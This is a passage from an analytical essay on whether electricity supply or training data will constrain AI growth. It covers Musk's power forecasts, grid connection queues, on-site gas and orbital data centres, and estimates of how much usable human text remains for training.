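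The example also shows why AI could run short of power despite using a small share of all electricity. Most of the supply already has users, so new data centres depend on additions to it. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add barely 15 GW a year of firm capacity, the part that grid operators can rely on when demand is highest, though the figure is rising. If S&P is right about 2027, new data centres in the United States and Canada will need more than that, even before counting cooling. Musk's conclusion therefore holds despite AI's small share, at least for companies that rely on the grid at all hours. The next section covers how they can avoid relying on it.

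Musk's argument is also weak because buyers who run short of power order fewer chips. Chip output can't keep outgrowing usable power for many years, since nobody would keep paying for chips they couldn't run. Morgan Stanley warns that customers who can't install computing capacity as planned could delay deliveries or cancel orders, and that makers of memory and optical parts would suffer most. TSMC saw no such fall in orders in 2026.

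### Chips in storage at Amazon

The best evidence for Musk's Davos forecast appeared in October 2026, when Business Insider reported on internal emails from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS expected to receive $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion worth each month after that. Some racks were going to intermediate warehouses because certain data centres had room for more racks but not enough electricity, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). According to one email, at least one team had no clear way to move incoming racks into data centres.

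Amazon is a large and experienced buyer. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that it couldn't meet all the demand in 2026, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD*. So a lack of demand doesn't explain why the racks were in storage.

The amounts look smaller when compared with Nvidia's sales. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) gives a consensus estimate of about $73 billion for Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2026, or $24 billion a month. At that rate, Amazon's August delivery would be about a fifth of a month's sales, and each later delivery about an eighth. Nvidia's sales have probably grown since, which would make these fractions smaller.

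Amazon expected to receive $17 billion worth of racks between August and December. Assuming a price of $4 million a rack, that is about 4,250 racks, or 306,000 chips. Even if Amazon had stored all of them, they would need only a little over 1 GW, and Musk's estimate for 2027 is 14 times as much. The number in storage must be lower, because the emails list expected deliveries and some racks went to sites that had power. Báo Mới points out that nobody outside Amazon knows how many racks are waiting or for how long.

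Amazon told Business Insider that keeping finished hardware close to its destination was "best business practice", and it denied that it lacked an overall plan for the racks. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership of racks before the data centre is ready. Previously, it usually took ownership when they reached the site. Some of the stock in Amazon's warehouses may therefore be racks that suppliers would once have held.

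Some stock is also unavoidable when deliveries are this large. Its value equals the value delivered each month multiplied by the average wait in months. At $3 billion a month, a two-week wait would put about $1.5 billion in storage, which is a normal precaution. A six-month wait would put $18 billion there, which would be a serious planning failure. The emails are therefore good evidence that power delayed some of Amazon's chips in 2026, but they give little indication of how long the delay was.

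Amazon, too, had problems besides electricity that more power stations would not solve. Infobae reports that an AWS infrastructure executive, Prashant Kalyanaraman, told his team that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in west Texas that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers.

Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI boom, estimated in September that the industry had $200–300 billion worth of chips in storage or without power, which would mean Musk's forecast had come true early and on a huge scale. His figure is probably much too high. It equals 8 to 12 months of Nvidia's data centre revenue at the spring rate, and the shortages of wafers and memory in 2026 would be hard to explain if so many new chips were idle.

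### What Musk knows and what he gains

Musk has learned about power shortages by building data centres faster than the grid could serve them. He told Patel that his team gathered many gas turbines for Colossus 2, ran into permit problems in Tennessee and moved the power plant a few miles across the border to Mississippi. The site now has 89 turbines that can generate about 2.5 GW, but emissions limits would hold their long-term output to about 1.24 GW, according to Barrientos in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*. SemiAnalysis expects the site to be about 300 MW short even with another 1.2 GW from a planned grid connection, a gap that batteries and adjustable computing loads would have to cover.

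He therefore knows first-hand how hard it is to get a gigawatt of power in one place quickly. His experience is with sites where a company wants power within months, so it is of little use for judging companies that began planning five years ago. It also does not make him an authority on how many gigawatts the whole industry will build.

Musk also makes money when electricity is scarce. Heffernan lists the companies that rent computing power from SpaceX. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026, and Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. The three deals total about $28 billion a year. Anthropic's rent is nearly $50 billion a year per gigawatt, the top of the range that SemiAnalysis reported in August. Rents like these would be hard to maintain if power became plentiful. Google can leave on 90 days' notice after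 an initial period.

At the G20 meeting, Musk said that some AI developers were leasing from SpaceX because it generates its own power and can bring computing capacity online sooner. *SpaceX строит собственные электростанции* (2026) reports that he named Google and Anthropic as examples, and that SpaceX is preparing to build a 1.2 GW power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. According to SemiAnalysis, xAI took a 49.9% share in 2025 in a joint venture to own about 900 MW of gas turbines.

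Musk's companies plan to make solar cells and turbine blades and to put data centres in orbit, all of which would be worth more if electricity on Earth ran short. Xataka's *La IA ha crecido tan rápido que su propia industria ya avisa* points out that his G20 speech was not a neutral warning, because it presented the shortage as a problem for governments to solve. He invited them to build a lot of generating capacity and offer the power to AI companies.

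Musk may have invested heavily in power because he believed his own warnings. But his financial interests are a reason to give more weight to his calculation of how many gigawatts the chips need, which anyone can check, than to an anonymous estimate that suits his business.

His own targets are also hard to reconcile with that estimate. SpaceX expects to have 2.5–3 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2026, and Musk said in October that he would be surprised if it had less than 13 GW a year later. That increase would take up about half of the 20 GW that North America can supposedly add in 2027, leaving the other half for all its competitors. If those competitors build at close to the rate SemiAnalysis expects, the shortfall will be much smaller than 15 GW. Even with enough electricity, SpaceX could miss its target because of cooling or electrical equipment, which Musk now names as its main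 limits.

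## How fast data centres can get electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that collects energy statistics, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the IEA in April 2026, gives this estimate and forecasts 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. By November the IEA expected 1,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 114 GW, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase in electricity use.

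The IEA expects the world's electricity use to rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would cause only about a tenth of that growth, and their share of the total would rise from 1.7% to 3%. China alone should add 2,600 terawatt-hours, five times the increase from all the world's data centres.

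The IEA lowered its forecast to allow for shortages of grid connections, memory, packaging and power equipment, so the forecast can't show that electricity will be sufficient. Forecasts that leave out these shortages are higher. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, found it plausible that AI data centres alone will have more than 100 GW of capacity by 2030. If they drew 70% of that on average, they would use over 600 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA expects them to use about 465.

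The same paper estimates that the largest single training run of 2030 will draw 4–16 GW, up from a little over 0.1 GW in mid-2025. Epoch AI and EPRI expect training compute to keep growing four to five times a year, but more efficient chips and longer runs reduce the power needed. For example, if compute grows 4.5 times in a year while chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt and runs last 1.15 times as long, power grows 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8 times. The paper's range is 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI and EPRI did not work out in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and they doubt the upper end most. At 16 GW, one training run would draw a seventh of the average power used by all data centres combined.

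### Why a small share can still be a shortage

Data centres cluster in a few places. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf's presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Data centres use 4–5% of US electricity and could use 9–17% by 2030, with much higher shares in eight states, according to Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* (2026). The IEA warns that developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland plan far more capacity than the local grids can support.

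In Texas, large customers, mostly data centres, had asked for 63 GW by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Some of these requests are speculative, as in Britain's queue, but even a small part of them would be a lot for one grid to absorb.

Developers can build a data centre in one or two years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA. A grid company that starts building a line only when a data centre applies for a connection will usually finish after the data centre is built.

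Headroom is the power left at the busiest hour after grid planners set aside a reserve for breakdowns. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that headroom across the United States will be negative by 2027. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, secured a reserve of 14.4% in its capacity auction for 2027–28, about 6.5 GW short of its 20% target.

Such a shortage rarely leads to widespread blackouts, because utilities generally refuse customers they can't serve reliably. The grid analyst Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026) that data centres may instead wait years for full service, or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. The shortage therefore mainly causes delays.

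Experts disagree about whether the United States is short of power stations or of ways to connect them to the grid. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that there is no energy shortage and that the difficulty is connecting new plants and data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think generation is also a major bottleneck. Both can be right, because slow connections keep new plants from supplying power. But faster connections alone would not be enough in the next two years. Based on satellite images of construction sites, Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, because few plants are far enough along in construction.

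### Waiting for the grid

Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a large customer, engineers study how it would change the flow of power and whether the network needs new lines or equipment. Operators usually handle applications in the order they arrive, so speculative projects hold up sound ones. When a project drops out, the engineers may have to redo their calculations for the rest.

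Data centres need new power plants to supply them, and the median US plant waited 55 months for its grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. Writers often misquote these figures as the wait for data centres. S&P Global reports that data centres themselves face queues of six years or more in key markets.

A completed study doesn't guarantee a connection. In PJM, about 57 GW of projects have passed their studies and received or signed connection agreements. Since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, largely because they failed to get permits, equipment or finance. A utility may also promise a data centre 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because it can't get electrical transformers or high-voltage switches. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that utilities often pay no penalty for such delays, even when the customer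 has committed billions of dollars.

Reformers want to change the order in which projects are connected to the grid and the kind of service they get. Grid operators can demand larger deposits, as Ofgem proposes in Britain, or prioritise the projects that are ready soonest instead of those that applied first. They can also carry more power on existing lines through better monitoring and control. Anthropic, which expected US AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, argued in 2025 that the US government could remove many of the obstacles without new powers from Congress.

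The quickest reform may be to connect data centres that agree to use less power at busy times. Suppose a grid has 750 MW to spare at its busiest hour. Its operator has to turn away a 1 GW data centre that needs full power all year, but can accept one that will cut its use by a quarter when asked. If the cut is needed for 100 hours a year, the data centre loses only 0.3% of its annual computing. S&P Global reports that an Nvidia system has demonstrated a 25% cut during grid stress without interrupting critical work.

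Texas already uses a version of this arrangement. In May 2026 its regulator approved a deal for a 1,099 MW gas plant to supply a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. The data centre must cut its consumption or switch to backup within 30 minutes of an instruction from the grid operator, so that the plant can send its full output to the grid. This protects other customers in an emergency, but the grid still loses supply from the plant the rest of the time.

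### Ways around the queue

A developer that can't wait for a full grid connection has several alternatives. The costs below are only roughly comparable because some are energy prices and others are building costs.

| Source of power | Typical wait in the US | Cost | Hardest part to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid connection | Several years | As little as $60 per megawatt-hour in Texas and Louisiana | Spare capacity, lines, electrical transformers |
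| Grid connection with cuts at peak hours | Shorter, where the operator offers it | Grid price plus a little lost computing | Rules on who must cut and when |
| Gas turbines on site | Three to four years for a large new turbine | $180–220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time | Blades and vanes, air permits |
| Gas engines or fuel cells on site | Often 18–24 months | About $5 billion per GW to build | Air permits, pipelines, workers |
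| Solar with batteries | Depends on land and permits | At least $1 billion per constant GW for cells alone, at Chinese prices | Imported panels, land, permits |
| New small nuclear reactors | Around 2030 or later | Uncertain until companies have built some | A proven commercial design |
| Orbit | Musk predicts 2028 or 2029 | Unknown | Rocket launches |

On-site gas is the alternative most developers have chosen. A plant built for one customer lacks the backup that the many plants on a grid give each other. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have over 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or more than 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Some of the extra capacity will power cooling, and the rest is spare.

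AI companies have reduced this cost by accepting more interruptions. Operators traditionally aimed to keep data centres running 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta aims for only 99% at many of its AI data centres, which allows 88 hours and lets it do without backup generators. On-site plants also need batteries, because an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half within a second, faster than a gas turbine can respond.

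The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 15–27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028, and companies to buy more than 50 GW of equipment a year by 2029. SemiAnalysis has counted 75 GW of binding orders, which would exceed the IEA's range even if only half were filled. But the IEA's satellite images showed that developers had cleared land or begun building at only about a fifth of the projects it tracked, and Holbrook and colleagues report that owners of failed projects have started reselling their turbines. The IEA's upper figure still looks low, since customers placed about 20 GW of those orders in the second quarter of 2026, after the images were taken. However, SemiAnalysis's forecast requires the industry to build far faster than it ever has.

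### Are turbine blades the limit?

On Cheeky Pint, Musk argued that blades and vanes limit the supply of gas turbines. These are the shaped metal parts that hot gas pushes against or flows around, and manufacturers have to cast them by a very specialised process. He said that only three companies in the world do this casting, that buyers can get every other part 12 to 18 months sooner, and that turbines are sold out through 2030.

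He may well be right about large turbines, but AI companies found other machines. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. Most of the newly counted manufacturers make piston engines. Others make fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Neither machine needs a large turbine's blades. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that bypassing the main turbine makers proved "far easier than many had feared".

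The substitutes are usually worse in some way. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a data centre that will use engines from a company that normally supplies cruise ships, and a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product.

### xAI's power plants

xAI was the first company to use on-site gas on this scale. In 2024 and 2025 it ran Colossus 1 on more than 400 MW of gas turbines. It later cut back when a 150 MW grid connection and batteries became available. Developers call this a bridge, and most on-site plants begin as one, with the generators moving to a backup role when the grid arrives.

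Colossus 2 needed far more power, and xAI chose the site for its power plant based on permit requirements. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power station site in Southaven, on the Mississippi side of the border. Mississippi regulators allowed xAI to run trailer-mounted turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit because they classed the turbines as temporary equipment. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

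xAI therefore had the site and the permit for a permanent plant within about eight months, and could run turbines in the meantime. A gas plant for the grid now takes at least four years to develop, even on optimistic assumptions. Much of xAI's advantage came from the exemption for temporary turbines, and opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court.

US air permits depend on how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. Most gas turbine plants that would emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant need a full federal review, with pollution modelling and at least 30 days of public comment. The law requires a decision within a year of a complete application, but preparing the application takes additional time. A federal exemption covers portable engines that stay on a site for less than 12 months. The Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January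 2026 that this exemption excludes turbines that burn 10 million British thermal units of fuel or more an hour. A turbine that size produces about 1 MW of electricity, so practically any turbine a large data centre would use is too big to qualify. Mississippi relied on a state rule instead, and the court case will help determine whether others can copy xAI.

Residents around Memphis complained about pollution from the turbines, Tom's Hardware reports. Local people bear most of the harm from such a plant, while its customers can be anywhere, so other states may be less accommodating than Mississippi. Developers already consider this when choosing states, which is one reason Texas will have more on-site power than any other.

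### Solar, batteries and nuclear power

Solar panels need no turbine, pipeline or air permit. On average they produce about a quarter of their maximum output, so a data centre that uses 1 GW around the clock needs about 4 GW of panels. Musk puts the price of solar cells in China at 25 to 30 cents a watt, so the cells would cost $1.0–1.2 billion. The buyer must also pay for frames, installation, land and enough batteries to last through nights and cloudy days.

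Solar power needs less land than people often assume. In the interview with Musk, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that panels for a constant terawatt would cover 1% of the United States, which is about 90 square kilometres per gigawatt. Musk agreed that Colossus would have been much easier to power with solar if not for US tariffs of several hundred percent on imported panels. He said that SpaceX and Tesla each aim to make 100 GW of solar cells a year. Finding land and getting permits would still take time.

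Solar adds less to a grid's reliable capacity than its maximum output suggests, because all the panels in a region produce power at about the same time. The benefit of adding more also shrinks quickly. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to almost 30 GW in September 2025. Over roughly the same period, the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour. Batteries help move the power to the evening, but their benefit also shrinks as more are added. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover every four-hour shortage, another one adds little, because the remaining risk is a longer shortage.

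Nuclear plants run day and night and could matter a great deal in the 2030s. Few new ones can open before 2030, however, so nuclear power won't relieve a shortage in 2027. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner plans to restart in 2027. The restart will add 835 MW to the grid. Amazon's contract for up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant, in the same state, takes power from reactors that already run, so other customers will have to get that power elsewhere. By January 2026, companies had announced about 45 GW of small modular reactors for data centres, to be built largely in factories. The IEA expects the first commercial ones around 2030 and thinks nuclear power's contribution to data centres will grow by only about 5 GW on average by then.

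Data centre owners can also get more computing from the power they already have. Nvidia estimates that about 30% of the power entering data centres is not used for AI computing, according to the Los Angeles Times. About a third of this loss occurs in equipment that changes the current's voltage or form. If new equipment cut these conversion losses from 10% of the supply to 1%, the share left for AI would rise from 70% to 79%, and a site could run 13% more chips on the same connection. This doesn't require a utility's approval, but it mostly helps new buildings.

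### Can companies simply pay more?

Energy makes up only 10–15% of the cost of owning and running an AI data centre, as Patel pointed out to Musk. Most of the money goes on chips. If the price of electricity doubled, an aluminium smelter would close, but the total cost of an AI data centre would rise by only 10–15%, which an AI company could easily pay. Some economists and AI researchers conclude that power can't limit AI for long, because AI companies can outbid almost everyone else and pay for equipment that others find too expensive.

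The prices above support the first part of this argument. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year would pay about $1.75 billion for on-site gas power at $200 per megawatt-hour, compared with $0.53 billion for grid power at $60. The extra $1.2 billion is only about a tenth of a year's revenue, even on the lower estimate of $10–12 billion.

But spending more doesn't shorten every delay. Tom's Hardware points out that even investors with unlimited funds face long lead times for equipment. Permit delays forced Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico and a Nebius site in New Jersey to switch to fuel cells, which pollute less. A late gas pipeline also delayed Project Jupiter. Both companies could afford the power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the binding constraint on US computing capacity and cites developers' "total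 focus" on getting power quickly. That focus, like the premiums developers pay for early power, shows that delay is expensive, but not how long it lasts.

A company can start sooner by paying another developer for its turbine or its place in a queue, but the seller then starts later, so the industry as a whole gains nothing. The total electricity available to the industry grows only when high prices lead manufacturers to expand, customers to use less or engineers to find substitutes. The increase from 12 to 22 manufacturers in a year shows that the supply of generators can respond quickly. High-voltage transmission lines take much longer to add because their builders need permission from many landowners and regulators.

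The cost argument is therefore convincing over five years or more, but much less so over one or two. High prices are a good reason to expect that AI companies will eventually get the electricity they want, but they are little help in predicting how many gigawatts will be ready in December 2027.

### Local opposition

Outbidding other electricity users also provokes opposition. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US data centre projects with a planned investment of $98 billion. Advanced AI data centres cost about $40–50 billion per GW including chips, so the 20 projects would total 2–2.5 GW if all were of that kind. That is a noticeable part of what the country builds in a year, though the count doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones. Some local governments have since temporarily banned new data centres. By August 2026, lawsuits were challenging these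 bans as unconstitutional, according to a headline listed by fasterplease.

People object to data centres' pollution, noise and land use, but higher electricity bills have become one of the main complaints. A new data centre can raise or lower bills. Suppose a grid costs $10 billion a year to run and sells 100 terawatt-hours, or $100 per megawatt-hour. If data centres buy another 10 terawatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, the same costs are spread over more sales and the price falls to $91. If the grid has to spend another $2 billion a year on plants and lines to serve them, the price rises to $109. Kauf found no consistent link between demand growth and price changes across US states, the European Union and parts of Asia from 2019 to 2024. But those years came before most of the current construction, and prices are more likely to rise on grids with little spare capacity.

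Regulators can make data centres pay for the equipment they need, which AI companies can easily afford. This would remove one reason for opposition, but it would not help people who live next to the turbines. A company can sometimes move to a county or state with less opposition, as xAI did. But each move takes time, and places with spare power and little opposition become harder to find.

### Data centres in orbit

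Musk proposes avoiding permits, tariffs and queues by putting data centres in space. In February 2026 he predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and probably closer to 30. A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way. Musk says it produces about five times as much energy as one on the ground and doesn't need batteries for the night. He also expects that within five years SpaceX will launch at least a few hundred gigawatts of AI capacity each year, more than the total then operating on Earth.

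Patel calculated that launching 100 GW of computing would take about 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, and Musk agreed. Each flight would carry 10 MW of computing, including solar panels and the radiators that get rid of heat. If a Starship lifts 100 tonnes, this equipment can weigh at most 10 kg per kilowatt. Launching 100 GW in a year would require a flight every 53 minutes. Musk thought 20 or 30 ships might be enough if each flew every 30 hours, but at that rate 10,000 flights a year would take 34 ships that never missed a flight. The example training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, whose chips would draw 24 GW, would need about 2,400 flights.

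Energy's small share of a data centre's costs is a serious problem for Musk's claim about price. If energy is 15% of the cost on Earth and free in space, everything else can cost at most 18% more before the orbital data centre becomes more expensive. If energy is 10%, the limit is 11%. That margin would have to cover the launch, solar panels, radiators, radiation protection and laser links to replace cables. It would also have to cover replacing chips sooner, because nobody could easily repair them. Musk replied that chips are quite reliable once the ones that fail early are removed, which SpaceX could do before launch.

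Musk's main reply was that energy on Earth is unavailable at the scale he has in mind, whatever its price. His case depends on electricity supply outside China staying close to flat. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), objects that flat supply is a policy choice that governments can change. Zvi accepts that solar panels work better in space, "except for the part where you have to put all of it in space". Governments and companies have many ways to expand supply on the ground, and the rapid growth in orders for gas engines suggests that they will use them. For data centres in orbit to be cheaper than those on the ground by early 2029, nearly all of these options would have to fall short, and Starship would have to fly more often than any rocket ever has.

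Musk's argument is stronger for the distant future. Supplying many terawatts for AI on the ground would require enormous areas of land and much political consent. No forecast for 2030 comes close to that amount. In December 2026, ten months into his 36-month timeline, SpaceX's planned 2027 expansion still relied on gas turbines, grid connections and cooling equipment on the ground.

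## Whether training data is the lesser limit

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, warned that AI is running out of data. He was speaking at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 13 December 2024, according to Reuters' *Smarter AI will become more unpredictable, ChatGPT creator says*. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," Sutskever said, according to a report from The Verge that Low (2024) reposted. He compared data to fossil fuel because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. The Decoder added that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly reaching the limits of ordinary pre-training.

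On 8 January 2025 Musk told Mark Penn, the head of a marketing company, that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", according to *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025). PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) gives a slightly weaker wording, "We've now exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". In both versions he added that this "happened basically last year".

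Musk has warned about shortages of data as well as electricity. The two warnings are compatible because he expects AI companies to turn to synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Data can still be the lesser limit even if human text runs out, provided that companies can replace that text at a reasonable cost.

### How much human text there is

Epoch AI's paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, substantially revised in 2024) estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central figures give a total of about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

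Much of this text is too poor or repetitive to be useful. Based on experiments with filtered web text, Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. They also count training on the same text several times as multiplying its value by three to five. The two adjustments would cancel out if a developer used a quarter of the text and got four times the value from it. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

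The largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the web's text grows by at most about 10% a year. If the datasets kept growing at their current rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in four more years. The paper's median date for using up the stock of text is therefore 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

Musk's remark was therefore premature if he meant all usable public text, although companies may have used most of the best material. By 2025 developers were getting close to that limit. Vladimir Nesov notes in the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* that Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. The usable 10% to 40% of the indexed web is 51 trillion to 204 trillion tokens before counting any repetition, so a dataset of 40 trillion equals between a fifth and four fifths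 of the usable text. The share actually used may be lower, because such datasets can include material from outside the public web.

The date when training text is predicted to run out has already moved once. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because they counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than collections of books and papers, which increased the estimated supply fivefold. The finding that models can learn from the same text several times multiplied the estimate by another two to five. A similar discovery could move the date again.

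Website owners are restricting the use of their data. Rogelberg describes a 2024 study of 14,000 web domains by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led from MIT, which found that owners had restricted as much as 45% of the material in some datasets. The size of the web includes text that crawlers are not allowed to collect.

### How much text a training run needs

Before 2022, developers mostly spent extra compute on larger networks. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and Gopher had been trained on only one or two.

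Combined with the rule for training compute, this ratio shows how much text a run needs. Let C be the compute, N the parameters and D the tokens:

C = 6 × N × D and D = 20 × N, so D = √(20C ÷ 6)

The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. If compute grows by a factor of five each year, the need for text grows by a factor of about 2.2, close to the historical growth in datasets.

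This gives 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens for the example run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That token count is almost three times the central estimate of the stock but below the upper end of its range. A stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach that size around the end of 2027.

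The formula matches Hoffmann and colleagues' projection for a model of 10 trillion parameters to within 4%. But the example run uses about 340,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla's did, so small errors in the formula matter. Using one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of text needed grows with compute to the power of 0.54 instead of 0.5. Extrapolating from Chinchilla with that exponent would raise the example's requirement from about 820 trillion to about 1,400 trillion tokens.

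Developers also have a commercial reason to use more text than the formula suggests, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run for customers. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. If a developer uses five times as many tokens per parameter with the same compute, the total amount of text rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Villalobos and colleagues expect this choice to move the date when text runs out from 2028 to 2027.

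Nesov argues that models that activate only some of their parameters need even more text. Each token trains only the experts it passes through, so each expert trains on a small part of the dataset. A token also takes less computation, so the same amount of computation can process more tokens. Nesov cites a January 2025 paper which found that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times higher if a model activates one parameter in eight, and six times higher if it activates one in 32. His baseline is 40 tokens per parameter rather than 20, based on Meta's measurements for Llama 3.

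| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Text for 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters active | 20 | 115 trillion | 820 trillion |
| All active, with five times the text per parameter | 100 | 260 trillion | 1,800 trillion |
| One parameter in 8 active | 120 | 280 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| One parameter in 32 active | 240 | 400 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

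Kimi K3 activates about one parameter in 27, so the last row is relevant to current models. On Nesov's figures, such a model trained with only eight times the compute of Grok 4 would need more text than the central estimate of the stock. This is the strongest argument that data could limit progress soon, and forecasts based on 20 tokens per parameter leave it out. A developer short of text could activate more parameters for each token and train on fewer tokens, but the model would then need more compute to reach the same performance, losing part of the advantage of using experts.

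### Using the same text again

Repeating text is the simplest way to get more training from a limited stock. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much repetition helps (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens, repeated four times, and an identical model on 178 billion different tokens, used once. The first model's error was only 0.5% higher.

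They fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
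| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

If a developer had 100 trillion tokens of good unique text, training on it 11 times would help about as much as training on 820 trillion new tokens. This would require processing 1,100 trillion tokens, about a third more than with new text. But the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so multiplying it by 16 would be wrong.

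The experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and repeating data might help less with much larger datasets. A reader of Nesov's post suggested that these datasets already repeat the same ideas in different words, so that descriptions of 10,000 churches may teach a model little more than descriptions of 1,000. Another reader replied that more text still helps with rare subjects, which a model may see only once in hundreds of billions of tokens. Both could be right about different kinds of knowledge. Researchers were still studying the value of repetition in October 2026, when *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* appeared.

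A developer with ample compute can do more than repeat the training text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They combined repeated passes with larger models and stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. They also trained several models separately and combined their predictions. With 200 million tokens, these methods together reached an error that their baseline needed 5.17 times as much text to match.

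Running several models for every answer would take a lot of computing power, so Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate the group. It was eight times smaller and kept 83% of the benefit. If the fivefold saving held at full scale, the example run would need about 160 trillion tokens. Based on their scaling laws, they predict that the improvement will persist with more text, but the full stock is about 1.5 million times larger than the dataset they tested. Their method also includes repetition, so its savings overlap with those in the table.

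Adding computer code is another way to stretch a limited supply of text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text doubled the effective number of tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language. Leading developers already use a lot of code, so they have probably already achieved much of this gain.

### Text written by AI

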